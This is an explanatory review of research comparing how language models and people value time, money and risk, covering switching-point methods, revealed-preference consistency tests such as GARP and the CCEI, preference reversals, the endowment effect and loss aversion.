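# How language models value time, effort and money, compared with people

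## What it means to compare a model's valuations with a person's

Large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Users now connect these assistants to their inboxes, calendars and bank accounts and, as *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes, hand over decisions that range from booking travel to choosing insurance. Most such decisions trade money against something else, as when a cheaper flight takes longer or a better insurance policy costs more. An assistant that books one of the flights has in effect put a price on the traveller's time, even if nobody told it what that time was worth.

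Economists have long estimated how much a person values something by offering choices, varying the amounts and noting where the answers change. Since about 2023, researchers in economics, marketing and computer science have given language models the same choices. Their results bear on whether a model's choices are consistent with one another and whether they resemble people's choices, two questions that are easily confused.

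### The basic terms

A *valuation* is the amount of one thing, usually money, that a person or model treats as worth the same as a given amount of something else. For example, someone who is indifferent between paying $15 for a taxi and walking home for forty minutes values avoiding the walk at $15.

Economists measure how much a person values something in two ways. *Willingness to pay* is the most someone would give up to obtain a thing. A music fan who would buy a concert ticket at $60 but not at $61 has a willingness to pay of $60. *Willingness to accept* is the least someone would take to give up a thing or put up with a burden. Once the same fan has the ticket, she might turn down every offer below $90. Because the two amounts may differ, the smallest refund a model will take for a delay does not establish what it would pay to avoid one. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US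 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) measures gains and losses by either amount. Elsewhere in the guidelines it uses "willingness to pay" as a label for both, which can mislead anyone comparing figures across studies.

The *discount rate* is how fast a reward's present value falls as the reward is delayed, so a more impatient person has a higher rate. If a person is indifferent between $100 today and $110 in a year, their discount rate is 10% a year, because 110 / 1.10 = 100. At rate *r*, a reward of *X* received in *t* years is worth *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today.

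### Rational and human-like

"Rational" here means having coherent preferences, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of models' preferences among outcomes, calls preferences coherent when they are complete (for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*). Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates transitivity, and a trader could charge that person a few cents for each swap indefinitely. The two conditions don't determine which drink is best or how much anything should be worth. A chooser who sold every hour of every day for five cents would satisfy both.

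Human-like choices match what people do, and people do not always choose coherently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you are given $1,000 and must choose between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure $500. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, you are given $2,000 and must choose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Most people gamble. Yet in both questions, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Playing safe in the first and gambling in the second is therefore human-like but irrational by the standard of expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice under risk. Someone who plays safe both times is rational by that standard but differs from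 most people on the second question.

A model can score well on resembling people and badly on rationality, or the reverse, and one score can rise as the other falls. Bini and colleagues found that larger or newer models gave more of the human, irrational answers to questions about preferences, but more of the correct answers to questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. The models date from the GPT-4 era, so their exact scores are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of question is a good reason to distrust any single score for how "human" or how "rational" a model is.

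A model's preferences can be more or less coherent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, with near-perfect transitivity. But how much a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different place in the list, or when a plainly worse third option was added.

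### Three roles for a model

Which people should a model's choices resemble? The answer depends on the job that the researcher, or the user, has given it.

In January 2023, the MIT economist John Horton proposed that models could stand in for survey respondents, in a paper he has since revised with two colleagues. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call such a model *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the idealised rational chooser of economic theory. They argue that models have absorbed an enormous written record of people shopping, haggling and complaining about prices, so a researcher can quickly and cheaply put one in a situation and see what it does. One example is a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. In the original survey, from the 1980s, about 82% of people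 called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave the question to GPT-4, varying the political identity they assigned it and the size of the price rise. The socialist and leftist versions always condemned the rise to $20, conservative and libertarian ones were more lenient, and bigger rises generally drew harsher verdicts.

When a model stands in for people, its answers should be compared with those of the population under study to the same question, because the purpose is to learn about that population. Horton and colleagues say that the results still need to be confirmed with real people. The comparison should cover the spread of answers as well as the average. Spread is a weak point, since GPT-4 gave the same verdict 100 times out of 100 in about half of the combinations of politics and price. A model's answers might represent one typical person, random draws from a whole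 population, or different characters that the model can play on request, and each interpretation needs a different test. Researchers do not agree on which interpretation is right, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review of the field.

An assistant that decides for a user should be judged by what that user would choose, rather than by the population average. A student with a free afternoon and a surgeon between operations should get different answers about whether to wait an hour for $10. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) applies this standard. Each of 267 Americans made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 more choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's earlier choices, another received the written instructions, and both had to predict the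 later choices. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Guessing would give 50%, so both copies missed a good deal about how the person chooses.

An assistant could instead be compared with a person who decides for somebody else. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had people choose risks and payment dates for themselves and for another participant, whose gains cost the chooser money. Individuals varied a lot, but most commonly they chose more cautiously and more impatiently for the other person than for themselves. An assistant could therefore closely resemble a human delegate and still misjudge its user. *Et Tu, Brute?* reports that an agent's ranking of the available options can also depart from the user's interest, even when it is prompted to serve that interest.

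Researchers may also ask a model for preferences of its own. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave twenty models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the task it picked. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices *revealed*, and preferences reported in answer to a question *stated*. When a model is asked for its own preferences, no human answer is the correct one. Comparing it with people can still be interesting as a description, but a model does not fail by differing from them. The sensible tests are whether its choices are consistent with one another and whether it acts on the preferences it states. The first is often easier to pass. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking for each of seven recent models predicted 94.4% of the stated choices held out from the fitting, but that these preferences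 failed to act as incentives.

In practice the roles overlap, because no user can spell out a preference for every case. When the instructions leave a trade-off open, the assistant's own defaults determine how the user's money and time are spent. Buchanan and Foster set out to measure these defaults.

### From yes-or-no answers to a price

A model asked what an hour is worth may just repeat a figure from its training text, so many studies make the model an offer and ask whether it accepts. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) told models that they managed a user's appointments and that the user could get a refund for waiting longer. The study varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps and repeated each offer five times, because the same model can answer the same question differently. It defined the price of the wait as the refund that the model accepts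 half of the time, called the *switching point*. This definition comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), which looked for the level of described pain at which models stopped pursuing points in a game.

Suppose a researcher offers a model five different sums of money for an hour's wait on the user's behalf, and makes each offer ten times.

| Offer | Acceptances out of 10 | Share on the fitted curve |
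|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0 | 1% |
| $10 | 1 | 8% |
| $15 | 4 | 40% |
| $20 | 8 | 84% |
| $25 | 10 | 98% |

The model switches somewhere between $15 and $20. To say where, the researcher fits a *logit model*, a statistical model that turns differences in worth between options into probabilities of choosing each. Here it gives an S-shaped curve:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × offer))

The values that best fit these fifty answers are *a* = −6.68 and *b* = 0.417. The curve crosses one half where *a* + *b* × offer = 0, at an offer of 6.68 / 0.417, or about $16. This switching point measures willingness to accept, because the offers were compensation for a burden. The value of *b* measures how sharp the switch is. A model that refused every offer up to $15 and accepted every offer above it would give a much steeper curve.

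The method assumes that higher offers make acceptance more likely, but this is not always true of models. In the waiting scenario, DeepSeek V3 tended to refuse rewards of exactly €10 or €100, a pattern that is lost when a smooth curve is fitted to the responses. The range of offers also affects the results. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used 49 offers between $1 and $25 and recorded any switching point outside that range as the nearest limit. Under one of the study's three wordings, Mistral Large 3 had a recorded value of $25 for all 193 countries, which means "$25 or more". The sensitivity to layout that Buchanan and Foster found distorts results most when a model is close to indifferent, as it is by definition at a switching point.

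The curve also describes different things for people and models. A human survey usually makes each person an offer once, so 40% acceptance means that four people in ten said yes. For a model, it means that one system said yes on four tries in ten.

How often a model varies its answer depends partly on its *sampling temperature*, a setting that governs how much chance enters into each word it produces. At zero the model gives its most probable answer every time, and higher settings spread the answers out. Buchanan and Foster show that the standard rule by which models pick their next word has exactly the form of a logit model. If *u* is the internal score the model gives to each answer and *T* is the temperature, then

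P(yes) / P(no) = e^((*u*(yes) − *u*(no)) / *T*)

The two answers are equally likely at any temperature when their scores are equal. So for a one-word answer, raising the temperature flattens the curve without moving the switching point.

That result covers a *direct answer*, where the model must reply with only yes or no. A *reasoned answer* comes after the model has written out its reasoning, so the temperature also changes what that reasoning contains. All six models in Cedro and colleagues' study accepted less money for an hour's wait when they reasoned first than when they answered directly.

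A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, income or, in the snow-shovel experiment, political identity. Horton and colleagues caution that simple demographic labels can produce caricatures. They put more trust in instructions that state a preference directly, such as caring only about efficiency.

### How economists price an hour of human time

Many of these experiments involve time, and economists have several ways to measure what time is worth to people. The simplest uses wages, on the reasoning that an hour spent waiting is an hour without pay. Another uses the choices people make when they travel. For example, a driver who pays a $5 toll to save twenty minutes values that time at $15 an hour or more. Economists use many such choices to estimate the *value of travel time*, the money a traveller would pay to shorten a trip by one hour.

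Travellers typically value an hour at well below their hourly pay. Studies cited by He et al. put it at about 25% of the after-tax wage or 30% of the gross wage, and at around half of after-tax wages in low- and middle-income countries. Governments use such figures to decide whether a road or railway is worth building, but the official values vary by traveller, trip and agency. The US Department of Transportation sets the value of an hour saved as a percentage of hourly income that depends on the purpose, mode and distance of the trip. A comparison by California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists the current federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for trips between cities, with waiting time counted double. California's own model uses $16.45 for a passenger on public transport.

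In surveys of patience, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and researchers average the answers into national scores. A study by He and colleagues uses one such score as a proxy for the value of time. The proxy is loose because these surveys measure a discount rate, and someone who waits a year for a larger payment can still use that year for other things. Wages and travel choices come closer to measuring the value of an hour.

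Researchers can take the human figures from earlier research (a *published benchmark*), or they can ask people the same questions they ask the model (a *matched human sample*). *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) used a published benchmark when it compared GPT-4o's value of travel time with estimates from 2001.

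## Budget experiments and consistent choice

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a language model's choices are consistent. They gave GPT-3.5 and 347 Americans the same kinds of budgets to spend, then checked whether the decisions made by the model, and by each person, could all come from one set of preferences. The method predates language models by half a century and doesn't require any view about what people or models should prefer.

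### Revealed preference

If you buy A when you could have afforded B, your choice reveals that you like A at least as much as B. If your choices are consistent, you won't later buy B when A costs less.

Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on apples and oranges, and the prices change.

| | Apple price | Orange price | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
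| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 apples, 4 oranges | $20 | $13 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 9 oranges | $20 | $16 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and kept $7, so they must like the week 1 basket better. In week 2 they could have bought the week 1 basket and kept $4, so they must like the week 2 basket better. These preferences cannot both be true if the shopper's tastes stayed the same and they always prefer more fruit to less.

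A contradiction can also run through a chain, as when someone chooses A over B and B over C, then pays more for C than A would have cost. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) covers both cases. Write *p*ₜ for the prices at purchase *t* and *x*ₜ for the basket bought, so that *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ is what basket *s* would have cost at those prices. Basket *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if

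*p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ

and indirectly revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. Choices satisfy GARP if, whenever *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ in either way,

*p*ₛ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ · *x*ₛ

A consistent chooser never buys a basket when another that they have shown they like at least as much costs less.

The economist Sydney Afriat connected this check to *utility*, a numerical score for how much the chooser likes each basket. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks every basket bought at least as high as anything else the budget allowed. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts of a good add less and less.) Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show that it is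 irrational in this sense. But many different utility functions can usually explain the same choices, so passing does not determine exactly what the chooser wants.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP is a pass-or-fail test that treats small and large violations alike. Researchers therefore usually report the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, they count A as revealed preferred to B only if B would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the chooser spent. They then lower *e* from 1 until the contradictions disappear, and the CCEI is the value of *e* at that point.

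For the fruit shopper, *e* = 0.9 sets the limit at 0.9 × $20 = $18. The other week's basket cost $13 in week 1 and $16 in week 2, so both comparisons still count and the contradiction remains. Once *e* drops below 0.8, the limit is under $16 and the week 2 comparison no longer counts. The week 1 comparison alone contradicts nothing, so the index is 0.80. The shopper spent $20 in week 2 when $16 would have bought a basket they had shown they preferred, so they wasted 20% of the budget. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends reading the index as a measure of overspending.

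The index depends only on the most serious contradiction, not on how many there are. Another flaw, which Andrews notes, is that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties very unlikely.

A high score also means little if careless choosers get one too. Someone who picked at random from the fruit shopper's two budgets would contradict themselves only one time in nine. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives a similar example in which random choices pass 82% of the time, or about 95% with a third good. If the number of purchases stays fixed, the pass rate for random choices approaches 100% as the number of goods grows, because random spending spreads thinly over many goods, while a contradiction requires spending heavily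 on particular ones.

### The GPT-3.5 experiment

Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker with 100 points to divide between two options. In the risk task, the options were two investments with equal odds of being the only one to pay out. In the time task, they were cash today and a cheque to be cashed in a month. The social task offered money for the chooser and money for a stranger, and the food task offered meat and tomatoes. Each prompt gave the return per point for both options, for example $0.80 for one and $0.20 for the other, and the returns changed at random from round to round. Each run had 25 rounds, and 100 runs of each of the four tasks produced 10,000 decisions in total.

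The people did 25 rounds of all four tasks. One in thirty received a bonus, which usually depended on one of their decisions, while the model had nothing at stake. The researchers also tested both the model and people with two other formats. One reversed the wording of prices, so that "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar". The other replaced the free division of points with a list of eleven options.

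| Task | People, standard format | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

*Average CCEI in Chen and colleagues' experiment.*

In the standard format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every task, and 81 to 95 of its 100 runs per task had no GARP violations. The test could detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. People's average scores were also high, equivalent to wasting 2% to 4% of the budget. The average in earlier human studies was 0.918, equivalent to wasting about 8%.

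Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5 and people responded to prices. They computed a rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative amounts chosen. A correlation of −1 means always choosing relatively less of a good as its relative price rises. GPT-3.5 scored between −0.95 and −0.99 in the four tasks, and people scored between −0.67 and −0.83.

To see what the choosers wanted, the researchers fitted a utility function to the choices. Leaving aside a rescaling that does not affect the ranking, it was

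*U* = *w* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *B*^*ρ*

where *A* and *B* are the amounts of the two goods. The weight *w* is 0.5 when both goods count equally. The curvature *ρ* is close to 1 when the chooser puts nearly everything into whichever good is the better deal, and lower when they spread their points.

| Task | Good that *w* applies to | *w*, people | *w*, GPT-3.5 | *ρ*, people | *ρ*, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
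| Risk | The larger payoff | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | Money today | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Social | Money for oneself | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | Meat | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

The differences between GPT-3.5 and people seem larger than Chen and colleagues suggest in calling them minor. People put almost three times as much weight on their own money as on a stranger's, while GPT-3.5 weighted the two nearly equally. With payment dates, people favored whichever date paid more, while GPT-3.5 spread its points between the dates. The human estimates also vary widely across tasks and people, but GPT-3.5's are almost the same whether the choice is between meat and tomatoes or between itself and a stranger.

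Dividing the points in proportion to the returns would produce these numbers, because that is the best plan when *w* and *ρ* are both 0.5. If a point returns $0.80 on one side and $0.20 on the other, the split is 80–20. In sample answers at those rates, GPT-3.5 split its points 80–20 in the social task, 75–25 in the time task and 70–30 in the food task. This doesn't prove that the model followed such a rule, but applying one to the printed numbers, regardless of what they stood for, would explain both the high consistency and the uniform estimates.

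The other formats lowered people's scores too, but GPT-3.5's fell further. With reversed prices, its price response nearly vanished in the risk and time tasks (−0.05 and −0.12) and turned positive in the social task (0.27). Chen and colleagues suggest that "50-50" is common in text about dividing things, so the model may have split its points evenly when the wording was unfamiliar. This cannot fully explain the lower scores, because an exact even split would have earned a perfect index. The price responses in the risk and time tasks fit better with a rule of dividing points in proportion to the printed numbers. When those numbers are points per dollar, this rule yields equal amounts of both goods at any prices, so there is no price response. But following this rule exactly would also earn a perfect index, so GPT-3.5 must also have chosen erratically.

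Other changes made little difference. GPT-3.5 scored about as well at higher sampling temperatures, though up to 9.8% of its responses at those settings were invalid. Its consistency and estimated preferences also stayed much the same when the prompt told it to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. Chen and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because users of different backgrounds would get decisions of the same quality. But it also means that GPT-3.5 fails as a simulation of people, because both consistency and preferences differ across demographic groups in humans.

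### Why consistency is not enough

Someone who always spends half the budget on each good will pass GARP at any prices. Their choices are exactly those of a person maximizing *A* × *B*, so by Afriat's theorem they count as consistent. This person will also score a perfect −1 on price response, because half the budget buys less of a good when its price rises. The price check can detect a chooser who ignores prices, but it can't distinguish a considered preference from an even split of the budget.

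A model that gives every point to the stranger also satisfies GARP, as does one that spends everything on tomatoes. Andrews, who proposes penalizing GARP violations during training, stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

Passing doesn't require a complex mind either. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered worms, which have 302 neurons, two kinds of bacteria in varying proportions. The worms' choices satisfied GARP, and a utility function that economists commonly use for human consumers fitted them well. The researchers distinguish this technical kind of rationality from reasoning, which it doesn't require or demonstrate.

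Even in people, consistency in one setting doesn't reliably predict consistency in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how consistently 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain made 22 investment decisions with how consistently they bought meat and vegetables over two years. The two scores were uncorrelated, possibly in part because seasons, discounts and chance affect real shopping more than they affect an experiment. When another 302 customers did risk, social and food tasks like those given to GPT-3.5, their scores on the different tasks were moderately correlated. A model's near-perfect score on four similar tasks is therefore weak evidence about how consistently it would shop.

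Another approach is to ask questions that have right answers. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 elements of rational decision-making, such as ignoring money already spent, and tests 49 of them with multiple-choice questions. One question offers a job paying $82,500 and another paying $75,000 with an even chance of a $20,000 bonus, and asks which has the higher expected salary. The second does, at $85,000. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it did no better than guessing on harder questions, such as how to respond to another player's move in a game. Models with fewer than 40 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, did not reliably beat guessing on any of the tests. Those models are long out of date. The benchmark can catch mistakes that GARP misses, but only on questions with a right answer, so it cannot settle matters of preference, such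 as how many tomatoes a kilogram of meat is worth.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Larger models also score high in the standard format and, unlike GPT-3.5, keep those scores when they have to pick from a list. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four models, 100 runs each. Two of the team had worked on the GPT-3.5 study, so this is not an independent replication. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 in both tasks, even when choosing from 21 options. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.95 or higher in the standard format, but choosing from the list lowered their risk-task scores to 0.853 and 0.902. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt lowered scores more, to 0.739 for Qwen in the risk task and 0.756 for Llama in the social task. The study did not test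 the reversed price wording, which had produced GPT-3.5's lowest score.

The index could stay steady while a model's preferences changed. The same team gave the models games about sharing, cooperation and risk, and found that presenting a list of options significantly changed 55% of the results, including some of GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's. Both models averaged a perfect score on the index in the risk budget task, but in the risk game GPT-4o was more cautious than people and DeepSeek-V3 was less cautious. GARP compares choices within one batch of questions, so it cannot detect a model whose choices are consistent within each format but reflect different preferences across formats.

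Closely related models can score very differently. *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing models in economic games, ran a similar 25-round investment task 30 times per model. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 all scored a perfect 1.0. Another version of DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 0.15 to 0.83, and the older Llama 3 from 0.2 to 0.74.

The evidence on personas conflicts. Wang, Yao and their co-authors found that none of the 14 personas they tried, including occupations, affected any model's consistency. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Differences in the tasks and models may explain the conflicting results. Until someone tests that, a consistency score measured without a persona may not hold for the same model with one.

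Consistency is also harder to find when the choices are about morality. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) compared each of 39 models with random choosers who faced the same options. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have been expected to do so.

The GARP tests of language models that Andrews reviewed in August 2026 date from 2025 or earlier, so evidence about the newest models comes from other designs. The closest to a GARP test is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The models it tested were all averse to risk and ranked investments consistently, though the order of the options could sway them. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though models that reasoned longer before answering did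 substantially better. Even recent models can contradict themselves when a test compares two ways of asking for a preference. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tended to pick one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

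## How models price gambles, losses and possessions

People depart from rational choice in predictable directions. They ask more for a mug they own than they would pay for the same mug, and they turn down bets that would make them richer on average because they might lose. A perfectly rational model would show neither pattern, one that made random errors would show no consistent direction, and a human-like one would make the same errors as people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of them. Since biases are so common, their direction and size are more informative than their presence.

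### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can prefer one gamble but put a higher price on another. For example, a safer gamble with an 80% chance of $10 and a long shot with a 25% chance of $32 both pay $8 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. It is inconsistent because people should put a higher value on the gamble they would rather have.

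One author ran the 2026 experiment that found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported it in a forum post that asked readers for criticism. Each model faced 28 pairs of this kind, plus eight in which one gamble was simply better. For each pair, the author used one call to ask which gamble the model preferred and two more to ask what price it would sell each gamble for. The calls shared no memory. With three wordings, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, the experiment took 25,920 calls across the four models.

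To measure inconsistency, let *p* be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble. Let *q* be the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble got the higher price, with a tie counting as half. Then

inconsistency = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

The first term measures the human pattern, which is choosing the safer gamble but pricing the long shot higher. The second measures the opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer gamble higher. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time. It prices that gamble higher in 30% of comparisons and prices the two equally in another 10%. Each tie counts as half, so *q* is 0.35. The model's inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

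| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer gamble higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least possible inconsistency, given *p* and *q* | 34.2% | 27.1% |

*Averages across the four models, with the main wording.*

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the totals alone are not enough to tell a bias from noise. But random answers would split evenly between the first two rows, while the models' errors favored the human direction by about four to one. The last row, the gap between *p* and *q* (0.45 in the worked example), is further evidence against noise, because it remains however the answers are paired and would be close to zero for random answers. The models also did well on the eight pairs with a plainly better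 gamble, so they could compare gambles when probability and payoff favored the same one.

All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. But nearly a third of the comparisons were still inconsistent. A company that used one model both to choose which sales lead to pursue and to put a price on each lead could therefore get opposite rankings.

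The comparison with people is loose because Lichtenstein and Slovic found individual people contradicting themselves, whereas the 2026 experiment compared answers from separate calls. A model could be consistent within every conversation and still value gambles differently when asked to choose in one conversation and to give prices in another. Asking for the choice and the prices in a single conversation would show whether the model contradicts itself, and the author lists this as a next step.

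The usual explanation of the human pattern is that people focus more on the payoff when they name a price, because both are in dollars, and more on the chance of winning when they choose between gambles. The same could be true of models, or they may have learned the pattern from the many descriptions of this experiment, and the results fit both explanations.

### Buying high and selling low

People usually want more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, even if it is an ordinary mug they have just received. Economists call this the *endowment effect*, and Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published well-known experiments on it in 1990.

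*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that language models would pay more for an object than they would accept to sell it, the reverse of the usual pattern in people. The study mainly tested small open models (versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1). One prompt told the model that it had just been given an object, such as a plain white mug, a notebook or a travel umbrella, and asked for the minimum price it would accept. Another told the model that it did not own the object and asked for the maximum it would pay. Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, would sell for $5.17 on average and buy for $7.89. Every other model in the test also set its buying price above its selling price.

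This mistake could cost more than the human one. A person with the endowment effect misses some worthwhile trades, but a model that acted on Qwen's prices could buy an average item for $7.89 and sell it back for $5.17, losing $2.72 each time.

The researchers first suspected that the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried two other selling prompts. In one, the owner had bought the item and now wanted to be rid of it, and the price fell to $3.84. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that someone else had asked to buy, and the price was $4.13, still far below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them favor fair prices over their own interests. Fairness alone would not produce the gap, since a fair price is the same for buyer and seller. The model would have to favor the other party in both roles,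 offering more as a buyer and asking less as a seller. It may instead have recalled shop prices when buying and resale prices when selling. The study did not test either explanation, and its models are much smaller than the ones most people use as assistants.

The study's wider aim was to see whether reasoning and emotion change models' decisions in the same way they change people's. In people, sadness tends to lower selling prices and raise buying prices, and disgust lowers both. To induce an emotion, the researchers either told the model to pretend to feel it or added a pattern of numbers representing it to the model's internal activity.

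| Qwen3-4B's condition | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Told to feel sad | $4.45 | $7.44 |
| Told to feel disgust | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Sadness added internally | $5.21 | $9.95 |
| Disgust added internally | $4.12 | $10.14 |

Telling the model to feel disgust lowered both its buying and selling prices, as disgust does in people. Adding sadness internally raised the buying price, also as in people, but barely changed the selling price. The gap between the two prices stayed reversed in every condition.

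A model told to feel fear refused almost every gamble, however good the odds. When fear was instead added internally, the model became more cautious but still took better gambles more often than worse ones. A persona prompt can thus shift a model's choices in the same direction as people's, but too far.

Without any emotion, Qwen3-4B came close to maximizing *expected value*, the average payoff over many repetitions, when it reasoned first. It took stated probabilities almost at face value and accepted gambles whose average payoff beat the sure amount, which made it more rational than people about known risks. But when it had to draw from an urn, it nearly always preferred a known half-and-half mix of colors to an unknown one. People also have this preference, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*, but usually much more weakly. The model also responded to ownership in the opposite way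 from people.

Reasoning also made the models' preferences more coherent in tests of four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity (no sudden jumps in preference) and independence (mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better).

### How much a loss counts

Most people would refuse a coin flip that wins them $11 or loses them $10, even though it favors them slightly. Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose under risk, explains such refusals by giving losses extra weight. In its simplest form, the value of gaining an amount *x* is *x*, and the value of losing it is −*λx*. The number *λ* is the *loss-aversion coefficient*. At *λ* = 1, gains and losses count equally. A person with *λ* = 2 accepts a coin flip only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss. (The full theory also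 bends the scale, so that each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.)

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated the coefficient for nine current and older assistants, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, 30 simulated participants each made 90 choices between a gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. A third of the gambles could end in either a gain or a loss. The study also included a tenth model, trained only to continue text, but yielded no coefficient for it.

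| Who chose | Coefficient *λ* | Gain needed to risk losing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| People, classic estimate | 2.25 | $22.50 |
| People, average of 150 studies | 1.96 | $19.60 |
| People, average of 17 studies | 1.31 | $13.10 |
| People, re-analysis of the 150 studies | 1.07 | $10.70 |
| Nine models | 0.88 to 1.59 | $8.80 to $15.90 |

*The last column uses the simplest form of the theory.*

Compared with the usual human figure of about 2, the models were barely loss-averse. Other tests found similar results. Tak and colleagues, for example, measured a loss-aversion coefficient near 1 for Qwen3 when it reasoned. But economists disagree about the human figure. The lowest estimate counts only gambles with equal-sized gains and losses, shown in no particular order. If that estimate is right, the models are about as loss-averse as people. All four human figures come from published experiments with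 different stakes and wording, so testing a matched human sample would help more than testing another model.

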